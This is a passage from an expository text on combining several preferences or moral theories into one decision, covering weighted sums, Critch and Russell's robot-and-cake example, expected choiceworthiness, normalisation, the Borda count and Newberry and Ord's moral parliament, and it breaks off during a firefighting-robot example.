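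Sometimes the correct weights still don't identify the plan. Suppose the members agree to toss a fair coin between A and B, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5. The lotteries over A and B lie on a straight line, so only equal weights make the coin toss optimal. With equal weights, A, B and every lottery between them tie at 5. An agent that knew only the weights could build on A for certain and still maximize the weighted sum. Critch notes that the same problem arises wherever the edge of the achievable set is flat, and that some points on a flat edge may give a player less than it could get without an agreement. One solution would be to adjust the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves and each set of weights selects a single point.

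Improving one option slightly makes the problem worse. If A+ replaces A, a fair toss between A+ and B gives each utility function an expected 5.5. But with equal weights, A+ scores 6 and B scores 5, so the agent always chooses A+ and u2 gets 1. A member that bargained for an even chance should therefore not accept equal weights instead.

A further difficulty arises when the members' own preferences are incomplete, as when a trustee serves three heirs who are each torn between several values. Suppose a rule always gives the group a complete ranking that satisfies independence, is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, and compares two options using only the members' attitudes to those two. Danan proves that the ranking must then be indifferent between all options.

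To see why, suppose each heir is so torn between two options that the difference in value could be equally large in either direction. The case is symmetrical, so society can't favour either option, and completeness requires it to be indifferent. The other conditions imply that society must stay indifferent if the heirs become less torn. But we can reach any set of attitudes by starting from a symmetrical case and removing some of the doubt, so society would have to be indifferent even when all the heirs firmly agree on which option is better. Danan's alternatives are to give up completeness and require agreement across a set of weighted sums, or to give up independence and judge each option by the least favourable sum.

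### Members with different beliefs

So far the weights have stayed fixed once the members agree on them. Critch shows that fixed weights are inefficient if the members have different beliefs about what the agent will observe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

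If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights produce this policy. With a weight below 1/3 on Alice, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it always splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives Alice everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these actions tie. The robot could break the tie by colour, but one player would still expect no more than 20.

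An efficient policy instead multiplies each player's starting weight by the probability that player gave to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so Alice's weight is now 0.9. She gets the whole cake because her weight is above 2/3. If each had been only 60% sure of their own prediction, the winner's weight would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would have split the cake. That is the right result, because each would have expected only 18 from the bet.

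The calculation resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The proof uses an imaginary world in which a hidden coin toss picks one player, whose beliefs are then true and whose utility function is the one that counts. Each player's starting weight is the chance of being picked. The efficient policies for the two players are exactly the best policies for a single agent in this world. As the agent makes observations, it becomes more confident that the toss picked the player who predicted them better, so it gives that player's utility more weight. The contract still maximises one expected utility, but that expectation is calculated using beliefs about the world that neither player holds.

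These gains depend on a disagreement in which at least one player is badly wrong. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give each player 15, less than the 20 they would get by sharing. Critch and Russell assume the players already know each other's beliefs and see no reason to change their own. If Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she may do better to learn it first, and Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the loser has a reason to break the agreement once the cake appears.

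When the members share the same beliefs, each observation multiplies all their weights by the same number, so the relative weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies again. This is true of a planner that cares about housing and wildlife but has a single forecast. The trustee's heirs may hold different beliefs, and so may the members within a planner that pairs each moral theory with its own picture of how the world works. In that planner, a theory that favours wildlife could lose influence because the forecast attached to it was wrong about traffic. Critch observes that this kind of updating might feel to the agent like discovering the answer to a moral question, although many people would say it confuses facts with values.

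## Adding the members up: weighted sums and common scales

Fixed, positive weights protect a planner from some avoidable losses, but the planner still has to find the weights. They seem to be readily available in cases of *moral uncertainty*, where a person can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what morality requires. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Her committee has one member for each moral theory she takes seriously, and her credence in each theory, meaning the probability she gives to its being true, looks like a natural weight for that member.

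Suppose the planner's u1 and u2 are rival theories of what makes a site good, rather than two values that both matter, and the planner doesn't know which theory is true.

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. Its critics named it *my favourite theory*, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. A planner with 60% credence in u1 would choose A from {A, B, C}. The main argument for the rule is that the planner never has to compare a point on u1 with a point on u2. The rule also matches what many people do. As Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and then try to act accordingly.

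The rule of acting on one's favourite theory depends on how we count theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. Both versions still require her to kill, but her favourite theory is now the one that forbids it.

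Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an agent who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. She is unsure how much extra weight is right, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions that disagree in a few rare cases. Because these versions count as separate theories under the rule, she must follow utilitarianism even when all 98 oppose it. Gustafsson answers that if the versions obviously belong together, there must be a principled way to group theories, and it can be built into the rule. If they don't, he argues, the objection rests on the assumption that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, and an agent who does that is open to money pumps.

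The "my favourite theory" rule also ignores how much is at stake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine and 40% sure that it is on a par with cannibalism. This person likes meat only slightly more than vegetarian food. Eating the meat seems reckless, but the rule recommends it.

It can also be right to choose an option that no theory ranks first. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who has equal credence in the view that chimpanzees' welfare matters and the view that it doesn't. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, although she is certain that it is wrong. C plays the same role in {A, B, C}.

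### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues' own default rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If the agent has credences p₁, …, pₙ in n theories, and CWᵢ(X) is the choiceworthiness of option X according to theory i, the agent should choose the option with the highest value of

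EC(X) = p₁CW₁(X) + … + pₙCWₙ(X).

This is the formula for expected utility, with theories in place of states of the world. The main argument for it is that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Suppose Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that it is wrong to eat a person, but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide.

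An agent can sensibly assign a probability to a moral theory's being true even if moral truths are necessary. The digits of π are necessary too, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

Others worry that the rule demands too much. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that failing to give to the very poor is as bad as letting a child drown in front of you, and the rule might require everyone with some credence in this argument to give away a large part of their income. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this depends on the credence and the stakes. They take the cost of saving a child's life to be about $3,200, and suggest that giving this sum matters at least ten times as much if Singer is right as keeping it does if he is wrong. A credence of 10% would then be enough to require the gift. But they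 think the ratio may be below 100, in which case someone with less than 1% credence could keep the money.

### The problem of units

That calculation compares the size of a wrong on one theory with the size of a wrong on another. The formula always needs such comparisons, and the theories' rankings don't supply them. As before, changing one function's units can change the winner. With equal credences, C wins on {A, B, C}, but if the planner multiplies u2 by three, B wins with an expected value of 15 against 14 for C. Each function's effective weight is its credence multiplied by the size of its unit, and the planner knows only the credence.

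MacAskill and colleagues show that we can't find the exchange rate by looking at a case on which two theories agree. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but if we treat one life as worth the same on both, the rate depends on whose life we use. Suppose a drug would give a person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 9 to the utilitarian and 5 − 4 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, it is worth 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

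Even a natural exchange rate can give one theory almost all the influence. In an example from Brian Hedden, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. One theory ranks outcomes by total happiness and the other by average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the agent must adopt the policy whenever its credence in the total view is above about one in 12 billion.

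MacAskill and colleagues allow that some theories can be compared. When two views differ on a single issue, such as whether animals have the same rights as humans, it is natural to assume that they give everything else the same importance, and that killing an animal is much worse on one view than on the other. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, similarly looks for classes of theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison.

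MacAskill and colleagues suggest that theories might measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale. Gustafsson objects that this replaces the problem of comparing theories with the problem of dividing credence between versions of the same theory. On a universal scale, there would be one version of utilitarianism on which everything matters a certain amount and another on which everything matters twice as much. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally well, so the agent has no basis for dividing its credence between them. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help either, since it gives the agent a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights.

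### Giving each theory an equal say

Even if two theories don't compare, the agent can adopt a convention, called *normalisation*, that puts them on one scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range, so that the best option on each theory scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If u1 and u2 are normalised this way on {A, B, C}, C wins with 0.7 against 0.5 each for A and B, whatever units the planner started with.

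Lockhart defended giving every theory the same range as fair competition among theories, but a theory's range depends on only two options, the best and the worst. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that puts all lies in its bottom class and nearly everything else in its top class. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Under this rule, Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

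MacAskill and colleagues propose equalising the variance instead. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, so it depends on every option. Suppose one theory gives fifty options a score of 0 and fifty a score of 1, while another gives one option a score of 0, one a score of 1 and the other ninety-eight a score of 0.5. The two theories have the same range, but equalising the variance makes a given difference in score count about seven times as much in the second theory as in the first.

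There are two arguments that variance is the right measure of a theory's influence. The first treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores every option the same never affects the choice, so a theory's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. That distance is √n times the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories at equal distances have equal variances.

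This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead measure it by the largest gap on any one option, the nearest uniform theory lies halfway between the best and worst scores. The distance is then half the range, so the same argument supports Lockhart.

MacAskill and colleagues find their other argument more convincing. It assumes complete uncertainty about how the agent's credence will be divided among theories. Giving a theory slightly more credence should then improve the agent's expected decision, judged by that theory's own standard, by the same amount for every theory. If the agent also uses the same scale to make its decisions, only equal variances achieve this.

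Equalising variances, unlike equalising ranges, can make an option lose because it was entered twice. On {A, B, D}, with equal credences, A and B tie for first place. If a developer submits A twice, u1's variance becomes 18 and u2's becomes 16.75. Equalising the variances then gives u2 slightly more weight, so B wins.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size. If we split one option into two descriptions, the descriptions share its size and the variance doesn't change. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't help if the duplicate is a separate option with the same value, such as a second site just like A. Its size then adds to A's, and the variance can still change.

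### A terrible proposal changes the winner

The agent must also decide which options to normalise over. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options, partly because nobody could work out the variance over every conceivable option. With this approach, an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others.

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Suppose the split is equal and he normalises by range. The last two columns give each proposal's expected score before and after someone submits the rat experiments.

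| Proposal | All species | Humans only | Without the rat experiments | With the rat experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, the disease project wins. It scores halfway between worst and best on the all-species theory and nearly as well as the cash transfers on the humans-only theory. Adding the rat experiments widens the all-species range from 10 points to 70. The disease project still scores five points higher than the cash transfers on that theory, but those five points are now a fourteenth of the range instead of half, so the cash transfers win. Equalising variances produces the same reversal.

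Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over efficient options. The cash transfers are better than the rat experiments on both theories, so the experiments no longer affect the scale, and the disease project wins either way.

This repair works well for proposals that can be discarded on every theory. But suppose the rat experiments had more medical value and scored (−50, 11). They would then be the best proposal on the humans-only theory, so they would be efficient and would count towards the spread. Although their expected score would be only 0.5, including them would again put the cash transfers ahead of the disease project, by about 0.88 to 0.87. A fixed exchange rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which applications arrive.

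### A plan that every theory regrets

When there are only two options and two theories disagree about them, normalising by range or variance gives both theories the same gap between best and worst, so the agent follows the more credible theory. A person who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine eats the meat, as they would under the "my favourite theory" rule.

Gustafsson shows that this can lead to a loss according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Suppose an agent has equal credence in theories T1 and T2 and is about to read a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. The choice the agent then faces depends on which theory the argument supports. Each pair of numbers gives an option's value on T1 and then on T2.

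| The argument supports | Bold option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| T2 | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |

In both cases, the bold option is better on the theory that the agent now finds more credible, so the agent takes that option under "my favourite theory", range normalisation and variance normalisation. But if T1 is true, there is only a 60% chance that the argument will support T1. Always being bold is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1, while always being safe is worth 4. The same calculation applies to T2, so the safe plan is better on both theories. Gustafsson, who had defended "my favourite theory" with Torpman, now rejects it for this reason.

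The stakes here oddly depend on which argument the agent reads, so Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a separate chance event sets them. The agent again follows a plan that is worse on both theories, worth 5.3 instead of 6.

The agent could avoid the loss by normalising over whole plans at the start, before it reads the argument. Gustafsson objects that its later choices would then depend on options it can no longer reach, which is also the objection to remembering refused options. The reply given there was that a remembered option may break a tie. A stronger claim is needed here, because normalising over the options available at the later choice clearly favours the bold option, so there is no tie.

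An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness with fixed exchange rates never follows a plan that is worse on every theory than another available plan. The same is true of any agent with fixed, positive weights. Gustafsson thinks the exchange rates are probably arbitrary, but that this may still be the best approach to moral uncertainty.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Fixed exchange rates can also lead to what philosophers call *fanaticism*: if one theory's stakes are large enough, it determines every choice, however little credence the agent has in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but has read that there are about 10¹⁹ of them, more than a billion for every human. If a sentient insect counted as much as a person, even a one in a million credence that insects are sentient would give them over a thousand times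 the weight of humanity. Heiyau therefore devotes almost all her time and money to a project she is almost sure is worthless.

Infinite stakes make this worse. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in a theory on which no good result can justify a lie. If we represent that theory by assigning a lie a value of minus infinity, the expected value of lying is minus infinity too. Doug would also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both options then have infinitely bad expected values, and once we add theories on which they are infinitely right, the formula gives no answer.

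Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested that Doug could accept the conclusion or have zero credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help when the formula gives no answer. Having zero credence in a theory means being certain that no evidence could support it, which is too confident about a view that some serious philosophers seem to have held.

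MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that the same problem arises under ordinary uncertainty, and they expect that whatever solves it there will also solve it for moral uncertainty. Someone who thinks there is a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, open only to churchgoers, faces the same calculation without any moral uncertainty. Heiyau's case supports this reply, since whether insects are sentient is arguably a question of fact.

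The usual proposal for ordinary uncertainty is to put an upper and a lower limit on utility, but this may not be enough for an agent with several theories. If each theory has its own limits and its own unit, one theory's limits may still be a billion times as far apart as another's. The agent would also need limits on the exchange rates between units, and those are the hardest part of the theory to justify.

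Doug could avoid this result in two other ways. He could treat the absolutist theory as only a ranking, on which lying is worse than not lying but not by any definite amount. Or he could compare the theories differently. The calculation assumed that a life has the same value under both theories, which makes a lie infinitely bad under absolutism. We could assume instead that a lie is equally bad under both. A life then has almost no value under absolutism, while under utilitarianism ten lives matter far more than one lie. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less natural. But if Doug gives it even a modest share of his credence, it can outweigh the 1% in absolutism, and he should lie.

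Normalising over the available options prevents most fanaticism, because a theory with 1% credence then accounts for at most 1% of the total range. But it does this by ignoring the size of the stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash's bargaining rule resists fanaticism somewhat better than expected choiceworthiness, though it isn't immune. They also think fanaticism may not be a mistake, since any rule that avoids it must sometimes reject a slightly smaller chance of an arbitrarily larger gain.

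### Theories that only rank, or don't always rank

Some theories only rank options, so they give no amounts to add. Suppose u2 only ranks B above C and C above A. We could represent it by giving A 0, B 10 and C any number between 0 and 10. With equal credences, C beats both A and B if its number is above 3 and loses to both if it is below 3, but the ranking gives no reason to choose one number over another. MacAskill and colleagues instead score each option by its place in the ranking, a method borrowed from voting. They then give these scores and the other theories' utilities the same variance.

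A theory can also leave options unranked, which gives that member of the committee incomplete preferences. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the theory's completions, as Hare did, but ranking one option above another only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness under every completion. This again requires unanimous preference, with the completions as the members.

The method works well if the theory has only a few gaps. For example, a theory might rank a career as an outstanding clarinettist above one as a mediocre philosopher, but not rank two excellent careers. It works badly for a theory on which one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. Suppose the agent has 0.01% credence in this theory and 99.99% in utilitarianism, and must choose between saving a hundred lives and curing a different person's headache. Utilitarianism scores these at 1,000,000 and 1. But one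 completion of the other theory gives curing the headache a trillion points and saving the lives 1 point. Weighted by 0.01%, the trillion points become 100 million, which is still enough to favour curing the headache. A theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false therefore leaves the two options unranked.

MacAskill and colleagues respond that a theory with so little internal comparability should not be directly comparable with utilitarianism either, so they scale each completion to have the same variance as utilitarianism. Even the completion that most favours the headache then has about the same gap between the options as utilitarianism, in the opposite direction, and the 99.99% credence in utilitarianism makes the weighted sum favour the lives.

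Tarsney objected with the example of a theory on which pleasure and beauty both have value but can't be compared. It seems that this theory and one that values only pleasure should agree on how much pleasure matters, yet MacAskill and colleagues treat the two theories as incomparable. They aren't convinced that this is a mistake, but as a fallback they suggest equalising the variance of pleasure and beauty within the first theory. The agent could then add the two values together, but only by using an exchange rate that the theory rejects.

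## Voting by delegates

Unlike a weighted sum, a vote needs no exchange rate between theories, only each theory's ranking of the options. Multiplying u1 by 10 doesn't change how it ranks the sites, so it doesn't change the vote. A vote can also include theories that only rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of these. Under it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems to make no sense to ask which gap is larger.

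A voting rule must specify how many votes each member gets. The agent's preferences don't determine this, because adding mixtures of u1 and u2 to the committee can change whether A or C wins without changing any unanimous preference. Under moral uncertainty, the agent can assign votes by credence, giving a theory with 30% credence 30% of the votes. Splitting that theory into versions that vote alike then doesn't affect the result, whereas it can change the result under the "my favourite theory" rule. A planner who holds two values, rather than being uncertain which is right, has no credences to use and must set the vote shares some other way.

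### Majorities that run in a circle

MacAskill and colleagues describe Julia, a judge who is confident that Smith is innocent of murder. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. A retrial would lead to an acquittal later, when a riot is much less likely.

| Julia's credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
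| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under "my favourite theory", Julia should convict Smith, although she has 65% credence in theories that rank conviction last. If she compares the verdicts two at a time, a retrial beats a conviction by 65% to 35% and an acquittal by 69% to 31%. Voting theorists call the retrial a *Condorcet winner* because it wins every such comparison.

Sometimes no option wins the vote. Suppose a trustee must sell a house, rent it out or keep it for family visits, and each of the three heirs has one vote.

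| | First heir | Second heir | Third heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | Best | Worst | Second |
| Let | Second | Best | Worst |
| Keep | Worst | Second | Best |

Selling beats letting by two votes to one, letting beats keeping, and keeping beats selling. If the heirs vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome. For example, if they start with selling against letting, selling wins the first vote and then loses to keeping.

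The heirs can even vote for an option when they all prefer another available one. Suppose another tenant offers a lower rent, and every heir ranks this offer just below letting at the full rent. The heirs first vote between selling and letting at the full rent, and selling wins. Keeping the house then beats selling it, and letting at the lower rent beats keeping it. The heirs therefore let the house at the lower rent, although all three prefer letting it at the full rent.

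The heirs are also open to the same money pump as the job candidate who paid the dean for three contract changes. A majority would pay to switch from letting to selling, from selling to keeping, and from keeping back to letting.

### The Borda count

The *Simpson–Kramer method* breaks a cycle by choosing the option whose heaviest defeat is the lightest. It always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject every rule with that property, with an argument William MacAskill first published in 2016. An agent's credences change as it learns, and they think that gaining credence in a theory should never make the outcome worse by that theory's standard. Their example is a military commander with four plans, P, Q, R and S.

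| A theory's ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| S, P, Q, R | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| S, P, R, Q | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Q, R, S, P | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| R, S, Q, P | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The Simpson–Kramer method chooses S before the change and Q after it, even though the only theory that gained credence, the one in the last row, ranks S above Q. Hervé Moulin proved that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can fail in this way.

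MacAskill and colleagues prefer the *Borda count*. To score an option, the agent counts how many options each theory ranks below it and subtracts how many that theory ranks above it. The agent then multiplies each result by its credence in that theory and adds up the products. In Julia's case, a retrial scores 0.68, an acquittal −0.08 and a conviction −0.60. In the commander's case, P scores highest before the change and S scores highest after it, and S is better than P according to the theory that gained credence.

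The Borda count also satisfies *Cancellation*, which means that all the options tie if the agent thinks that, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. This is awkward for the planner, because the rankings alone don't show that C is close to the best on both theories and D is not. With equal credences in u1 and u2, A, B and C tie, because u1 ranks them A, C, B and u2 ranks them B, C, A. A, B and D tie for the same reason. MacAskill and colleagues consider the view that the middle option should win such ties, but reply that this would be a form of risk aversion, which their default rule doesn't include.

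The tie is also easy to break by adding a site that nobody would build on.

| Menu | Winner under the Borda count |
|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | Three-way tie |
| {A, B, C} and a worse version of A, at (9, 0) | A |
| {A, B, C} and a worse version of B, at (0, 9) | B |
| {A, B, C} and D | C |

A developer who wants A to win therefore only has to submit a slightly worse site next door. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar example, in which a runaway train is heading for five people. The agent can flick a switch to divert the train onto a track where it will kill one person, push a man in front of the train to stop it, or do nothing. Flicking the switch wins. But if the switch can go left or right with the same effect, and the agent counts these as two options, doing nothing wins.

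MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size when they equalise variances. Doing the same here solves the problem for the switch, but it doesn't help with the site at (9, 0), which is a separate place.

Removing an option can also change the result. Jason, a manager choosing among three applicants, has credences of 30%, 30% and 40% in theories that form a cycle like the heirs'. The Borda count selects the applicant ranked first by the 40% theory. If the applicant ranked second by that theory withdraws, the one it ranks last wins by 60% to 40%. MacAskill and colleagues admit that someone could reasonably find this objection compelling. The alternative, as with variances, is to count every conceivable option.

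Voting theorists often criticise the Borda count because voters can gain by misreporting their rankings. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this objection doesn't apply when the voters are moral theories, which can't lie. It still applies to a committee of people, such as the trustee's heirs, so the count is less suitable for them.

Gustafsson also applies his objection to normalisation to the Borda count. With only two options, the count always selects the one ranked higher by the more credible theory. In his example of the bold and safe options, it therefore leads to a plan that is worse on both theories.

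Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, proposes returning to majority comparisons and keeping every option in the *uncovered set*. Roughly, this rule removes an option only if another beats it and does at least as well against everything else. Tarsney argues that this mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods. For the heirs, the rule removes only the lower rent, so the trustee still has to choose among selling, letting and keeping.

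### A parliament that bargains

These rules don't account for how much a decision matters under each theory. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain before they vote, and can give way on issues that matter little under their theory in exchange for support on the ones that matter most. For example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

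A party with 90% of the seats would normally have no reason to make such a deal, since it would win every vote anyway. Bostrom therefore added an "extra trick" in which the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so even a small party has something to trade. Without the delegates' knowledge, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, which avoids the drawbacks of making decisions at random. Bostrom presented the parliament as a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

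Trading votes can prevent some of the losses from treating choices separately. The planner described earlier could have 4 points of housing or 1 of wildlife, and then 1 of housing or 4 of wildlife. If u1 and u2 have equal numbers of delegates and the delegates make no deal, they can expect each decision to be a coin toss, so the expected total is (2.5, 2.5). If each side gives way on the decision where it has less to gain, the total is (4, 4).

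In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) developed Bostrom's idea into a five-step rule they call *proportional chances voting*.

1. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it.
2. The agent puts forward the options, and the delegates may add new ones.
3. The delegates negotiate, and may trade votes on one issue for votes on another.
4. Each delegate votes for one option.
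5. The delegates expect a draw in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes, but the agent simply takes the option with the most votes.

Suppose u1 and u2 have the same number of delegates and the menu is {A, B, C}. If the delegates make no deal, each side votes for its favourite and expects an even chance of A or B, which is worth (5, 5). C is worth (7, 7), so both sides gain by agreeing to vote for it.

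The agreement has to be binding, however. The table gives the expected utilities for u1 and u2 under the imagined draw.

| | u2's delegates vote for C | u2's delegates vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| u1's delegates vote for C | (7, 7) | (3.5, 8.5) |
| u1's delegates vote for A | (8.5, 3.5) | (5, 5) |

Whatever the other side does, u1's delegates do better by voting for A and u2's delegates do better by voting for B. The compromise would therefore fail if either side could break its promise when voting.

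Both sides prefer C to the draw as long as u1 has between 30% and 70% of the seats, the same range as the weights that made C best in a weighted sum of u1 and u2. Multiplying u1 by 10 shifts the range of weights but not the range of seats, because u1's delegates then compare 70 with 50 instead of 7 with 5 and still prefer C. The parliament therefore doesn't need a common scale, but it does need a ranking of lotteries from each theory. If a theory only ranks A above C and C above B, its delegates can't determine whether to accept C.

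Newberry and Ord argue that compromises are easier to reach with a parliament than by maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They suggest that a parliament could even choose an option below the line between A and B, such as D, which is not best under any weights. Their voting method gives the delegates little reason to choose D, because at least one side prefers the draw to D however the agent divides the seats.

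The secret final step can also leave a minority with less than it negotiated. Suppose u1 has 80% of the seats. Without a deal, the draw is worth (8, 2). The delegates could agree to give A 55% of the votes and C 45%, which would be better for both sides, at about (8.7, 3.2). But A then has the most votes, so the agent builds on A and u2 gets nothing.

### Fanaticism and its price

Newberry and Ord claim that their parliament is less vulnerable to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, because a theory gets no extra seats for implying that every decision is enormously important. If someone has a one-in-a-million credence that insects are sentient, one delegate in a million represents that view. Such delegates can still save their bargaining power for the issues they care about most.

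Newberry and Ord also expect the parliament to take some account of stakes. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. The other views all strongly oppose the pie, and one with 10% credence strongly opposes the clams too. None strongly opposes the curry, so they think the delegates would probably settle on it, although the example isn't detailed enough to prove this.

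A parliament of delegates can run into majority cycles, and voting on decisions separately can produce a combined outcome that is worse according to every theory than rejecting all the proposals. For example, suppose three theories have equal seats and vote on three proposals on different days. Each proposal has a value of 1 according to two of the theories and −3 according to the third, with a different theory losing each time. Every proposal passes by two to one, but together they have a value of −1 according to each theory.

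Delegates who considered all three proposals at once could agree to reject them. At the extreme, a parliament that met once and planned the agent's whole life would avoid the problem, but that is impossible in practice. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense about which decisions to bring to the parliament. They think avoiding fanaticism almost requires intransitivity, and cite Nick Beckstead's result that any approach to ordinary uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or intransitive. They concede that political theorists don't agree on what an ideal parliament would look like.

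### How much the voting rule matters

The research organisation Rethink Priorities released a Moral Parliament Tool in 2024 that lets users choose the delegates and compare ways of dividing a charitable budget. In one example, based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), utilitarians of various kinds hold two thirds of the seats. The parliament considers nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare, and the prevention of global catastrophes.

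| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Spread across several causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining, or a separate budget for each worldview | Spread most widely |

The delegates and projects are the same in every row. Some of the differences come from how the tool works, since ranked choice voting gives all the money to one project. Rethink Priorities also assumed that extra money does less good the more a project already has, which favors splitting the money, but found the same general pattern without this assumption.

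New information about a project can also change the results under some rules more than others. In another parliament, with equal seats for every worldview, Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed scale of one catastrophe project by ten. The project then did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The researchers struggled to agree on the numbers for the projects and worldviews, so the tool is better evidence that the choice of rule matters than that any particular charity deserves the money.

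### When context changes the weights

The order of the votes led the heirs to choose the lower rent against a unanimous preference. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that a unanimous preference can also be overridden when an agent trusts its theories to different degrees in different contexts. In their example, which uses a weighted sum, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The country is under blockade, so the insulin may save many lives, but the robot can't reliably work out the long-term consequences in the time it has.

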